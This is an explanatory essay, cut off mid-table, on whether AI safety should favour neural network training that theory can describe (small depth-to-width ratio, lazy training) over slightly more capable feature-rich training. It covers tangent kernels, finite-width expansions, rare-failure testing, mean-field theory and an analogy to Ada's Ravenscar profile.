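# Should AI Safety Favor Training That Stays Analytically Tractable over Training That Is Slightly More Capable?

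## How width, depth and parameterization decide what theory can describe

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does something useful. Language models and image classifiers are neural networks. Developers learn how such a model behaves mostly by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. Physicists and mathematicians have also developed equations, most of them since 2018, for calculating how some networks behave.

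The equations work well in some settings and fail in others. Much depends on choices a developer makes before training: the number of neurons in each layer (the width, n), the number of layers (the depth, L), and the rules for how initial weights, output scale and learning rates change as a network grows (the parameterization). A network is analytically tractable when people can solve equations for its behavior, exactly or with a controlled error, without simply running it. The question for AI safety is whether developers should stay in the settings where this is possible. Their models might be somewhat weaker, but overseers could calculate some of what a model does as well as test for it.

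What theory can describe depends mostly on two design choices: how deep the network is relative to its width, and how far training moves its internal features. These are easy to confuse, but a developer can set them separately, and mathematics that suits one combination can be useless for another.

### Layers, initialization and training

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the signals from the layer below, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and sends the result to the layer above. A popular nonlinear function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights in those sums are the adjustable constants. For each input, every hidden layer produces a pattern of n numbers. These patterns are the network's features, its internal description of that input.

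At initialization, before training begins, the computer draws each weight at random, usually from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Two networks of the same design therefore start out as different functions, so a theory of initialization describes the average and spread of all the possible starting functions. Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The learning rate sets the size of the moves.

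None of this is secret. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out, a researcher can record every weight and every signal, and the obstacle to theory is complexity. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, break that complexity down by writing the trained function as a Taylor series around the initial weights θ₀:

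f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) f′(x; θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)² f″(x; θ₀) + …

The series has infinitely many terms, and more of them matter the further the weights move from θ₀. Every term is random because θ₀ is random, and the final weights θ depend on the entire history of training. These problems would make the series intractable for an arbitrary function with billions of parameters, but the width of a neural network makes it easier to analyze.

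### Why an infinitely wide network is solvable

Suppose a network has one hidden layer and its output is 1/√n times a sum over its n neurons. At initialization the neurons' contributions are independent draws from the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem the distribution of the output over random starts approaches a Gaussian as n grows. Halverson (2025) derives this result, which goes back to Neal in the 1990s, in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI* and notes that it extends to deep networks, image networks with many channels and attention networks with many heads. A Gaussian with zero mean is fully determined by its covariance, which measures how strongly the outputs on two inputs vary together across random starts.

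Training simplifies as well. The central object is the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs x and x′:

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

The kernel, a sum over all the weights, measures how much a training step on the example x′ also shifts the output on x. With small steps, gradient descent changes the output at x by the learning rate times the sum, over the training examples, of each example's remaining error multiplied by its kernel with x. This holds for any network, but it is not much use on its own because the kernel involves every weight, differs between random starts, and changes as the weights move.

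At infinite width, the kernel is an average over so many neurons that the law of large numbers fixes its value in advance. It also stays constant during training, because the network can fit its data with only a tiny change to each weight. With the prefactor 1/√n, each outgoing weight has an influence of order 1/√n on the output, so a training step moves that weight by about 1/√n. Each move changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and the n moves together change it by an amount of order one.

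Only the function and its first derivative then survive in the Taylor series. The network behaves like a linear model in its weights, and its training has an exact solution. For squared error, and averaged over random starts, the fully trained prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. Statisticians know this as kernel regression. Each prediction is a weighted blend of the training targets, and anyone with the architecture and the training inputs can compute the blending weights before training has happened. Solvable does not mean cheap, however. The matrix Θ(X, X) has a row for every training example, so a million examples give it a trillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows as the cube of the number of examples.

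A worse drawback of this limit is that the network learns no features. After training, its hidden layers respond to an input exactly as they did at the random start. Roberts and Yaida call infinite width a poor model of deep networks partly for this reason. They add that real trained networks, unlike the infinitely wide solution, depend on the details of the learning algorithm.

### The expansion in 1/n

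Real networks have finite width, which restores effects that disappear in the infinite-width limit. Halverson computes the leading departure from a Gaussian distribution for a network with one hidden layer. He measures it with a fourth-order cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian, and finds that it shrinks as 1/n. Because the departure is small in wide networks, it can be studied with perturbation theory, which treats a hard problem as a solvable one plus a series of corrections in powers of a small number. In *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023) use the language of particle physics, in which an infinitely wide network corresponds to particles that do not interact and a wide but finite one to particles that interact weakly. Their calculations cover networks only at initialization.

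Roberts and Yaida carry the idea through training. They expand the distribution of trained functions as

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

where p₀ is the infinite-width answer, and they stop after p₁. At this order the Taylor series needs four terms: the function and its first three derivatives. The fourth and later derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or below. The two additional terms do real work. A nonzero second derivative allows the kernel to change as the weights move, and the third derivative allows the rate of that change to vary. So the truncated theory contains some feature learning, and its answers depend on the learning algorithm, as they should. The trained distribution comes out nearly Gaussian.

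One might expect the accuracy of this truncation to depend on width alone. In fact each layer adds its own small departure to those below it, and the number that controls the corrections is the depth-to-width ratio, L/n. Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes:

- **L/n near zero.** Neurons hardly interact and the infinite-width solution is a decent description. Such a network may have several layers, but relative to its width it has no depth to speak of.
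- **L/n small but not negligible.** Interactions matter, and the first correction accounts for them accurately. Physicists call this weak coupling: the first few terms of the series suffice.
- **L/n large.** Coupling is strong, later terms are as large as earlier ones, and behavior swings wildly from one random start to another. The expansion has nothing useful to offer.

They judge that most networks in practical use have a reasonably small L/n, the ratio of depth to width. The boundary also depends on the architecture. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, shift the workable range toward larger L/n.

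How far to trust this depends partly on outside checks, because Roberts and Yaida deliberately left their experimental comparisons out of the book. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) computed the complete first-order corrections to the statistics of the neural tangent kernel and compared them with randomly sampled networks. The two agreed from a width of about 20 upward, which is tiny by modern standards.

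Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, built a field theory directly from the equations for how a signal passes through a network, and arrived at the same expansion parameter, depth over width (L/n). But their expansion also requires the initial weights to have a small enough variance. It breaks down at the critical point, the border between networks in which signals die out and networks in which they become chaotic. Roberts and Yaida, by contrast, recommend initializing at criticality and find well-behaved corrections there. These results don't flatly contradict each other, because the two constructions differ: Grosvenor and Jefferson treat layers far from the input, where the layer-to-layer behavior has settled down. Still, a small L/n may not be the only condition a developer has to meet.

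### A signal in a deep linear network

Deep linear networks are simple enough to solve at any width and depth, so they show where the expansion holds and where it fails. They have no nonlinear function, so each layer only multiplies the signal by a matrix of random weights.

Suppose every layer has n neurons and every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/n. Let q be the average of the squared neuron values in a layer, a measure of signal strength. Given the signal coming into a layer, each neuron's output is Gaussian with variance equal to the incoming q. The outgoing q is therefore the incoming q times the average of n squared standard Gaussians. That average has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so the mean of its square is 1 + 2/n. The layers are independent of one another. After L of them the mean of q is what it was at the start, while the mean of q² has grown by a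 factor of (1 + 2/n) per layer. The relative variance of the squared signal is therefore

(1 + 2/n)^L − 1

The recursions of Roberts and Yaida combine to the same formula. To first order in 1/n it is 2L/n, twice the depth-to-width ratio.

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | First-order estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.016 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 25% | 28% |
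| 256 | 256 | 1 | 200% | 633% |
| 12,288 | 96 | 0.008 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At 32 layers the first correction is still usable, but when depth equals width it is wrong by a factor of three. The last row has the shape of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and there the first-order theory is almost exact. The 1.6% applies to a linear network of those proportions, not to GPT-3 itself, which is nonlinear and has attention, normalization and residual connections that this calculation leaves out. The figure still reflects how wide large language models are for their depth.

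For linear networks, 1/n is the critical weight variance, at which the average squared signal neither grows nor shrinks with depth. If the variance is 10% too high, the average grows 21-fold over 32 layers; if it is 10% too low, only about 3% of the signal's average square remains. Even at the critical value, individual networks can differ widely from the average. When depth and width are both large, the logarithm of q is roughly Gaussian, with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. When L/n is 4, the typical network has lost about 98% of its squared signal, but a few rare ones amplify it so much that the average over all random initializations is still 1. These figures support Roberts and Yaida's description of networks this deep as practically useless.

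Even when L/n is small, a network that is very nearly Gaussian in its ordinary behavior can be much less so in its tails. This affects high moments, which are sensitive to rare and extreme values. In the linear network, the moment of order 2m of a neuron's signal exceeds its Gaussian value by a factor of about exp(m(m − 1)L/n). At GPT-3's proportions, the fourth moment exceeds its Gaussian value by 1.6%, while the twentieth is about twice its Gaussian value.

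Nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proves that, for ReLU networks of depth L and width n at initialization, the mean square of the kernel divided by the square of its mean grows as exp(5L/n), up to constant factors. The kernel settles on one value for all random starts if width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but it remains random if depth and width go to infinity together.

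### Lazy and rich training

So far the question has been how a network's shape affects its statistics, mostly before training. How far the features then move is a separate matter, and a model with two weights is enough to show what controls it. Let the output be

f = (ab − 1)/γ

with both weights starting at 1. The initial output is then 0. Let the target be 1. The divisor γ is the richness. Subtracting 1 removes the initial output, which a small γ would otherwise magnify. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) contains the same recipe for full-sized networks, together with a matching adjustment of the learning rate to keep the early pace of training the same.

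The model fits the target when ab = 1 + γ. Its tangent kernel is (a² + b²)/γ². The two weights start equal and gradient descent updates them identically, so they stay equal and a² equals ab throughout training. The kernel therefore grows by a factor of 1 + γ, from 2/γ² at the start to 2(1 + γ)/γ² at the end.

With γ = 0.01, the kernel grows by 1% and each weight moves from 1 to about 1.005. With γ = 10, the kernel grows elevenfold and each weight more than triples. To reach the target output of 1, the linear approximation would set both weights to 1 + γ/2, but the true output at those weights is 1 + γ/4. This is 1.0025 for γ = 0.01, which is close enough for most purposes, and 3.5 for γ = 10.

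Researchers call the small-γ case the lazy regime. Internal features barely change, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the features change substantially to fit the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the word "lazy" and showed that the effect is not specific to neural networks. The result covers almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, which corresponds to 1/γ. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights travel and the gap between the model and its linear approximation both shrink at least as fast as 1/α. Even the two-weight model above, which is as narrow as a network can be, becomes lazy when γ is small.

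Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from Chizat and colleagues in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. Two runs use the same width, data and target but different output multipliers. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the error also falls, but the weights hardly move.

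The same control works in realistic architectures. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in several kinds of image network. When γ was small, changing it did not change the loss curve, as expected if the networks had reached the lazy limit. This was also true of the vision transformers.

They also found that the best learning rate scales as γ² in the lazy regime, and as γ^(2/L) when γ is very large. The two-weight model reproduces both scalings. Near the solution, gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below γ²/(1 + γ), which is about γ² when γ is small and about γ when γ is large. The latter matches γ^(2/L) for a depth of L = 2. When comparing the regimes, a learning rate tuned for one value of γ can therefore be badly wrong for another.

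The features in the infinite-width solution stay fixed because of the prefactor 1/√n, and a developer can pick another prefactor. Suppose the output is 1/n times the sum over neurons, and the learning rate is larger by a factor of n. Each outgoing weight then has an influence of order 1/n on the output, but the larger learning rate moves the weight by an amount of order one, so the n contributions still add up to a change of order one in the output. Every neuron now moves appreciably, however many there are. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states that laziness "is not a necessary consequence of the infinite width limit." Simon and colleagues describe it as widely accepted by now that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

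The maximal update parameterization, or μP, extends this idea to networks of any depth. It sets initial weights, output scale and learning rates so that the network keeps learning features at any width. μP is useful in practice because a developer can tune settings such as the learning rate on a small, cheap model and reuse them on a large one, provided both are wide enough. Under the older 1/√n parameterization, training gets lazier as the network gets wider, whereas under μP the degree of feature learning does not depend on width, so γ controls it.

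### Shape and richness combined

The two choices are separate but influence each other somewhat. Hanin and Nica showed that in the older parameterization a ReLU network's kernel moves during training if the network is deep enough for its width. For one training step on one example, the relative change per unit of learning rate is about L²/(n·n₀) times exp(5L/n), where n₀ is the number of inputs. This goes to zero as the width n grows with the depth L fixed, but it may not if depth grows too. They conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning" at small but nonzero L/n, in which a network is stable enough to train and flexible enough to adapt to its data. Roberts and Yaida's first-order theory describes a regime of this kind, capturing feature learning as a correction that is tied to L/n and small when L/n is small. Richness changes features on a different scale, and in a network with μP and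 γ = 10 their movement is not a small correction.

| | Lazy training (small γ) | Rich training (γ around 1 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small L/n** | The kernel is nearly the same for every random start and nearly fixed during training. Kernel regression gives the answer, with corrections in L/n. | The network starts out nearly Gaussian, then training reshapes its features by an amount that does not shrink with width. An expansion around a fixed kernel fails; mean-field equations, which follow the population of neurons through averages, take its place. |
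| **Large L/n** | The kernel differs greatly from one random start to the next. A small enough γ can still hold it fixed during training, so the network acts as a linear model, but one whose kernel has to come from measuring that particular network. | Random starts differ greatly and features also move far. Neither L/n nor γ is small, so there is nothing to expand in, and training itself may be unstable. |

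People tend to overlook the upper right cell, where a very wide network still learns features strongly. Making the network wider under μP will not change that. A small L/n at initialization also doesn't show that the trained network is nearly Gaussian. The Gaussian came from adding up many independent contributions, and Halverson lists loss of independence, alongside finite width, as a way for the central limit theorem to fail. Rich training routinely destroys independence. The 200 student neurons, for example, began in unrelated random directions and ended up clustered around three. The 1.6% for a network of GPT-3's shape describes the network before training. To apply the 1/n expansion to the trained model, someone would also have to show that its features had stayed close to where they began.

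## The case for keeping networks where theory works

The argument for restricting training starts from a limit on testing and ends with a claim about how much capability would be lost. Some of its five premises are much better supported than others.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests cannot rule out failures that are rare but severe. | Partly arithmetic, partly empirical, since better sampling narrows the gap | Below, and in "What oversight a tractable network allows" |
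| 2. Calculating behavior from the weights takes approximations, and overseers need to know how wrong these can be. | Mathematical | "What oversight a tractable network allows" |
| 3. Theorists know the error only where some quantity is small. | A claim about present theory, which new methods could overturn | "The case for strong feature learning and a theory to match" and "Physics methods for strong coupling and whether they transfer" |
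| 4. Developers choose that quantity. | Mostly a fact of engineering | Below |
| 5. Keeping it small may cost little. | Empirical | The two sections on cost, and "Whether developers would accept the price" |

If all five hold, developers should keep the quantity small, at least in models whose rare failures would do serious harm.

Nobody seems to have argued publicly for this whole proposal, and no laboratory appears to have adopted it. The argument combines separate views, such as Roberts and Yaida's judgment that most networks in practical use already have a small L/n. Many physicists who work on AI safety also hope that real networks are close enough to the solvable limit that theory can describe them with one or two corrections.

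The nearest published proposals restrict something other than training. One of them, *Provably safe systems* (2023), describes aligning neural networks by fine-tuning as valuable but inadequate. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms, extracting those algorithms into verified code, and not deploying the networks themselves. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) look for guarantees through interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

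### What testing can miss

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its responses. Estimating p from random responses with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) samples. For p near 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%, that is about ten million runs of the model, the figure *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, gives. Showing only that failures are rarer than some level takes fewer samples. If N independent tests turn up no failure, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be about three per million responses, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that answers a billion requests a day.

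Such failures do occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a supposedly safe model rarely produced harmful outputs but would still produce them at deployment scale.

Testers can sample more efficiently than by drawing at random, though. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling budget toward partial responses that look more likely to end in failure. Importance sampling instead draws from a model altered to fail more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), an earlier method of this type needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. An estimate with 10% error would then take 50,000 to 100,000 samples instead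 of a million.

So the gap is smaller than the simple arithmetic suggests, but it remains. The importance-sampling work estimates the chance of a harmful output for a prompt that testers already have. If only one phrase triggers a failure, testers have to try that phrase to find it, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token sequences.

Calculation can have this problem too. An average failure rate is taken over some set of inputs, and a theorist who assumes the wrong set can miss the same phrase. But the work a calculation requires might not grow as failures get rarer.

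### Why the size of the error matters

In principle, we can calculate a ReLU network's average output over its inputs exactly. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the network is a linear function wherever the on-off pattern stays the same. But a thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so in practice we have to approximate the average. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is developing estimators that do this.

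We can use an approximation to rule out a rare failure only if its error is smaller than the failure's probability. A calculated failure rate of one in a million is useless if the calculation could be off by one in a thousand. The approximation also has to be accurate in the tails, where rare failures occur, because a network that is nearly Gaussian on average can be far from Gaussian there.

Perturbation theory is attractive here because it lets researchers estimate the size of each neglected term in advance. When the expansion parameter is 0.01, the first correction is of order 1% and the second of order 0.01%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not strict bounds, because a large coefficient can make a correction much larger. For lazy training, where the small parameter is γ, Chizat and colleagues proved a bound on how fast the gap to the linear approximation shrinks.

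The argument is weakest at the word "only" in premise 3. Deep linear networks are an exception, since theorists can solve them at any width and depth, although nobody would deploy one as a language model. Physicists also study strongly interacting systems with tools such as renormalization, which describes a system at increasingly coarse scales. If any of these tools gave reliable error estimates for strongly coupled networks, most of the reason for the restriction would disappear.

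### What developers control

Width and depth are design decisions, and γ is a number in the training code. Developers also control the strength, s, of any residual connections:

next layer = (layer's own computation) + s × (previous layer)

The number that has to be small, in the analysis of Roberts and Yaida, is really ν × L/n, where ν depends on the nonlinear function. In a network without residual connections, ν is 5 for ReLU, 2 for a linear network and 2/3 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. For a ReLU network with residual connections, and with initial weights tuned so that signals neither grow nor fade, their result simplifies to

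ν = (1 − s²)(5 − s²)

In a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 0.125. Without residual connections, ν × L/n is 0.63 and the first correction is unreliable. With residual connections and s² = 0.9, the product falls to 0.05. As s approaches 1, ν approaches zero, which is why Roberts and Yaida say that residual connections can extend the range of networks their theory describes arbitrarily far.

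However, the tuning that keeps signals stable also shrinks each layer's own contribution in proportion to 1 − s², so the deeper network is tractable partly because each layer does less. Practitioners usually set s to exactly 1, where no such tuning exists, so they need other methods, such as normalization, to keep signals stable. The formula describes networks at initialization, so it doesn't show that a trained residual network is tractable.

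How small L/n has to be also depends on what an overseer wants to know. Roberts and Yaida estimate where their theory stops working by calculating how much information two groups of neurons in the same layer share. For a ReLU network without residual connections, the limit is

L/n = 4 / (5 × (20 + 3m))

where m is the number of neurons in the two groups together. That gives 0.016 for ten neurons but only 0.0003 for a thousand. The L/n of GPT-3, 0.008, falls between these values, although its residual connections should raise both limits. A network can therefore be "wide enough" for a question about a few neurons and not for a question about many.

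Still, if most practical networks do have small L/n, keeping it small should sacrifice little capability. This supports premise 5 for the network's shape. It has no bearing on how much capability lazy training sacrifices, because lazy training is a separate choice.

### Three versions of the restriction

The proposal could mean at least three things, with different prices and different benefits.

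The strict version is to train lazily, with a small γ. The linear description then works whatever the network's shape, although at large L/n overseers have to measure the particular network's kernel. This version has the firmest mathematics but probably sacrifices the most capability, since the network loses most of its ability to learn features.

The moderate version allows feature learning and restricts only the network's shape, keeping the depth-to-width ratio L/n small. It would change current practice least, but it also guarantees the least, because strong feature learning can undo the nearly Gaussian behavior that a small L/n provides at initialization. Once feature learning is more than a small correction, overseers would need a different theory for the trained network.

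The partial version leaves the initial training alone and restricts fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage in which developers adjust a pretrained model's behavior. Let f₀ be the pretrained model, X the fine-tuning inputs and y their targets. If fine-tuning is lazy, uses squared error and runs to completion, the new output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

with the kernel Θ measured on the pretrained model. The second term is everything that fine-tuning changed. An overseer could calculate which examples shifted a given answer and by how much. For a model with a single output and ten thousand examples, the matrix has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. But f₀ remains as opaque as before, so the formula gives no help with a dangerous behavior that the model picked up in pretraining and that fine-tuning left in place. Anyone who shares the view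 in *Provably safe systems* that fine-tuning is an inadequate route to safety will find this version too narrow.

### A precedent from real-time software

Engineers who write critical software have already accepted a similar restriction. Programs in the language Ada can run several tasks at once, each with a deadline, and in some systems a single missed deadline can make the whole system fail. Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017) explain in *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* that programs that use all of Ada's tasking features freely are not feasible to analyze. In 1997 a workshop in Ravenscar, England, agreed on a subset of these features that engineers can analyze.

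The Ravenscar profile bans features that programmers find useful. A program may not create new tasks while it runs, because its total demand for processor time would then vary. Only one task at a time may wait in a queue, because otherwise the waiting time would depend on the queue's length. The profile even forbids an instruction to pause for ten milliseconds, because another task could interrupt just before the pause began and the program would wake up late. Programmers have to specify the exact wake-up time instead.

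In return, engineers can calculate the longest time R that a task could take to finish:

R = C + B + Σⱼ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

C is the task's worst-case computing time, and B is the longest time a lower-priority task using a shared resource can delay it. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which needs Cⱼ of computing time once every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up. Since R is on both sides, engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing.

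Suppose three tasks share no resources. One needs 2 milliseconds in every 10, a second needs 5 in every 20, and a third, with the lowest priority, needs 20 in every 50. For the third task, the calculation gives successive estimates of 20, 29, 36, 38 and 38 milliseconds. The task therefore always finishes within 38 milliseconds, inside its deadline of 50, even when the other tasks interrupt it at the worst possible moments, which a test might never produce. Under a quicker rule, independent periodic tasks always meet their deadlines if they use less than 69% of the processor. These three use 85%, so the full calculation is needed.

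The restriction has lasted, and ISO/IEC published a recent edition of the official advice, *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*, in 2025. Earlier Ada subsets for critical systems excluded tasking altogether, and Ravenscar allowed part of it once scheduling theory could analyze it. *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021), from the software company AdaCore, describes a second profile that lifts some of the bans for programs that need timing analysis but not the most stringent safety certification. A rule for neural networks could likewise be loosened as theory improved.

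### Whether networks have an equivalent

The guarantee in Ada covers only deadlines, so a program can meet all of them and still do the wrong thing. It also depends on worst-case computing times, which engineers have to supply from measurement or a separate analysis. Within those limits, the guarantee holds for one particular program in every situation that program can encounter.

Nothing comparable seems to exist for a trained language model. The theory of small L/n describes how networks vary across random initializations, but an overseer has to judge a particular network. Lazy training comes closer, because its linear description applies to an individual network once someone has measured that network's kernel. But a formula for the output on a given input doesn't guarantee anything about all inputs, and the overseer could have found that output by running the model. To get something like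 a Ravenscar proof, theorists would have to use the simpler structure to bound the output over a whole class of inputs.

They would also need something to compare the bound with. Unlike a deadline, which the specification gives as a number, "harmful" has no numerical definition, and a proof about a poor numerical proxy for harm could give false comfort.

Ada programmers can imitate some banned features with additional code, and AdaCore points out that this puts complexity back into the system under analysis. Developers confined to lazily trained networks could do much the same by chaining many of them together with ordinary software. The system people use might then be intractable even if each network in it was tractable.

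## The case for strong feature learning and a theory to match

The restriction fits networks to the theory that already exists. The opposite approach is to let developers train the most capable networks they can, and to build a theory that fits those networks. Simon and thirteen other theorists argue that such a theory is possible and has begun to appear. They discuss which networks theorists should study, not whether developers should restrict training. Still, their argument bears on premise 3, that theorists know the size of their errors only where some quantity is small. If theory can describe networks that learn features strongly, developers have less reason to give up feature learning.

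### Which limit to study

Simon and colleagues value the lazy limit because it can be solved exactly, which lets theorists calculate how an architecture affects what a network learns easily and predict the average test error on a given dataset. But they think lazy networks are too unlike the ones people use. Because the features stay fixed, the lazy theory often predicts that a network needs much more data than real networks do. It also leaves out most of what makes real training hard to analyze. They conclude that this limit is "not the right one to study." However, they cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning, which supports the partial version of the restriction.

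They object to frozen features, not to infinite width, because infinitely wide networks that learn features also obey definite equations. Simon and colleagues suggest that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid in a computer simulation. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has proved it or made it precise, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that developers could not get any other way.

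How to scale depth is less settled than how to scale width. In a residual network, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by L or by √L as the depth L grows. Both rules give a stable infinite-depth limit, but transformers trained under them reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

### What the theory could do for safety

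Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics." It would predict aggregate quantities, such as the test loss and the overall geometry of the features, from the architecture, the data and the training rule. The physics of gases similarly predicts pressure without following each molecule.

They give two reasons to expect a theory of training to help with safety. First, governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is difficult to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. Second, the theory could test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on. They often assume, for example, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity, and that each mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network. If the assumption about mechanisms is false, an auditor who removes a harmful mechanism from one place may leave copies of it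 elsewhere.

Both reasons are still unproven. Researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature, and Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems.

They also answer several arguments that the project is hopeless:

- **Researchers have tried for decades without success.** Simon and colleagues reply that the successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that other major sciences also took decades.
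- **Theorists understand only toy models.** They agree that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time. Meanwhile, theories of individual parts are already useful, such as the rules for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones.
- **Only high-level behavior matters.** They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and expect to need all three.
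- **AI will understand itself before people do.** They expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. That forecast may not last, but they add that human oversight needs a theory people can read, which holds whoever discovers it.

The second and third replies are stronger as arguments about science than about safety. Knowing how to set a learning rate does little to help anyone predict when a model will deceive its users. By the replies' own comparison, learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's goals.

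### How mean-field theory works

Dynamical mean-field theory is the main tool for analyzing wide networks that learn features. Physicists developed it for disordered systems such as spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) adapted it to the training of deep networks.

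The simplest case has two layers of weights and one hidden layer between them. For an input x, each hidden neuron receives a signal h(x), applies the nonlinear function φ, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight z. The output is

f(x) = (1/γn) × the sum over neurons of z φ(h(x))

with a learning rate proportional to γ²n, so that the initial pace of learning depends on neither γ nor n. Let Δₐ be the remaining error on training example a, and let S(x, xₐ) be the similarity of two raw inputs, their inner product divided by the number of input dimensions. With very small training steps, each neuron changes at these rates:

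rate of change of h(x) = γ Σₐ Δₐ z φ′(h(xₐ)) S(x, xₐ)

rate of change of z = γ Σₐ Δₐ φ(h(xₐ))

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. No other neuron appears on the right-hand side, so the rest of the network affects a neuron only through the errors Δ, which every neuron shares.

The errors in turn depend on the neurons only through averages. Two of these are enough:

- The **feature kernel** Φ(x, x′) is the average over neurons of φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′)). It measures how similarly the hidden layer responds to two inputs.
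- The **gradient kernel** G(x, x′) is the average over neurons of z² φ′(h(x)) φ′(h(x′)). It measures how similarly the output depends on the hidden signals for two inputs.

Together they give the tangent kernel, here with the learning rate included:

Θ(x, x′) = Φ(x, x′) + G(x, x′) S(x, x′)

The first term comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the incoming ones. The output at x changes at the rate Σₐ Θ(x, xₐ) Δₐ, as in any network trained in small steps.

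As in the lazy limit, the law of large numbers makes these averages deterministic as n grows, so theorists can replace the n neurons with a single typical neuron whose starting values come from a known Gaussian distribution. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) calls this a statistical decoupling, in which each neuron interacts with the rest of the network only through population averages. Unlike in the lazy limit, the averages change throughout training.

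This makes the problem circular. The neurons' paths depend on the errors, the errors depend on the kernels, and the kernels are averages over the neurons' paths. A solution therefore has to be self-consistent, meaning that the kernels that drive the neurons must equal the kernels those neurons produce. Bordelon and Pehlevan find it by repetition:

1. Guess how the kernels change over the whole of training.
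2. Use them to calculate the errors at each time.
3. Draw many random neurons and calculate how each would change under those errors.
4. Average over these neurons to get new kernels, mix them with the old ones, and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

With three hidden layers, this usually takes about 15 rounds. Deeper networks need two more averages because the same random weights carry signals forward and gradients backward, which makes the signals and gradients correlated. Some earlier theories ignored this correlation, which works when γ is near zero but fails as γ grows.

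### An example that can be solved by hand

Suppose the network is linear, so that φ(h) = h, and has to learn one example with S = 1 and a target of 1. Then h changes at the rate γΔz, and z changes at the rate γΔh. If τ is γ times the error accumulated so far, the solution is

h = h₀ cosh τ + z₀ sinh τ

z = z₀ cosh τ + h₀ sinh τ

where h₀ and z₀ are the starting values, independent of each other with mean 0 and variance 1. The averages of h² and z² are both cosh 2τ. The average of hz is sinh 2τ, so the output is sinh(2τ)/γ. Training ends when the output reaches 1, which means that sinh 2τ = γ. By then, both kernels have grown by a factor of

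√(1 + γ²)

This agrees with Bordelon and Pehlevan's general result for linear networks with one hidden layer. Perturbation theory would expand the answer in powers of γ, giving 1 + γ²/2 after the first correction.

| Richness γ | Exact kernel growth | First correction only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
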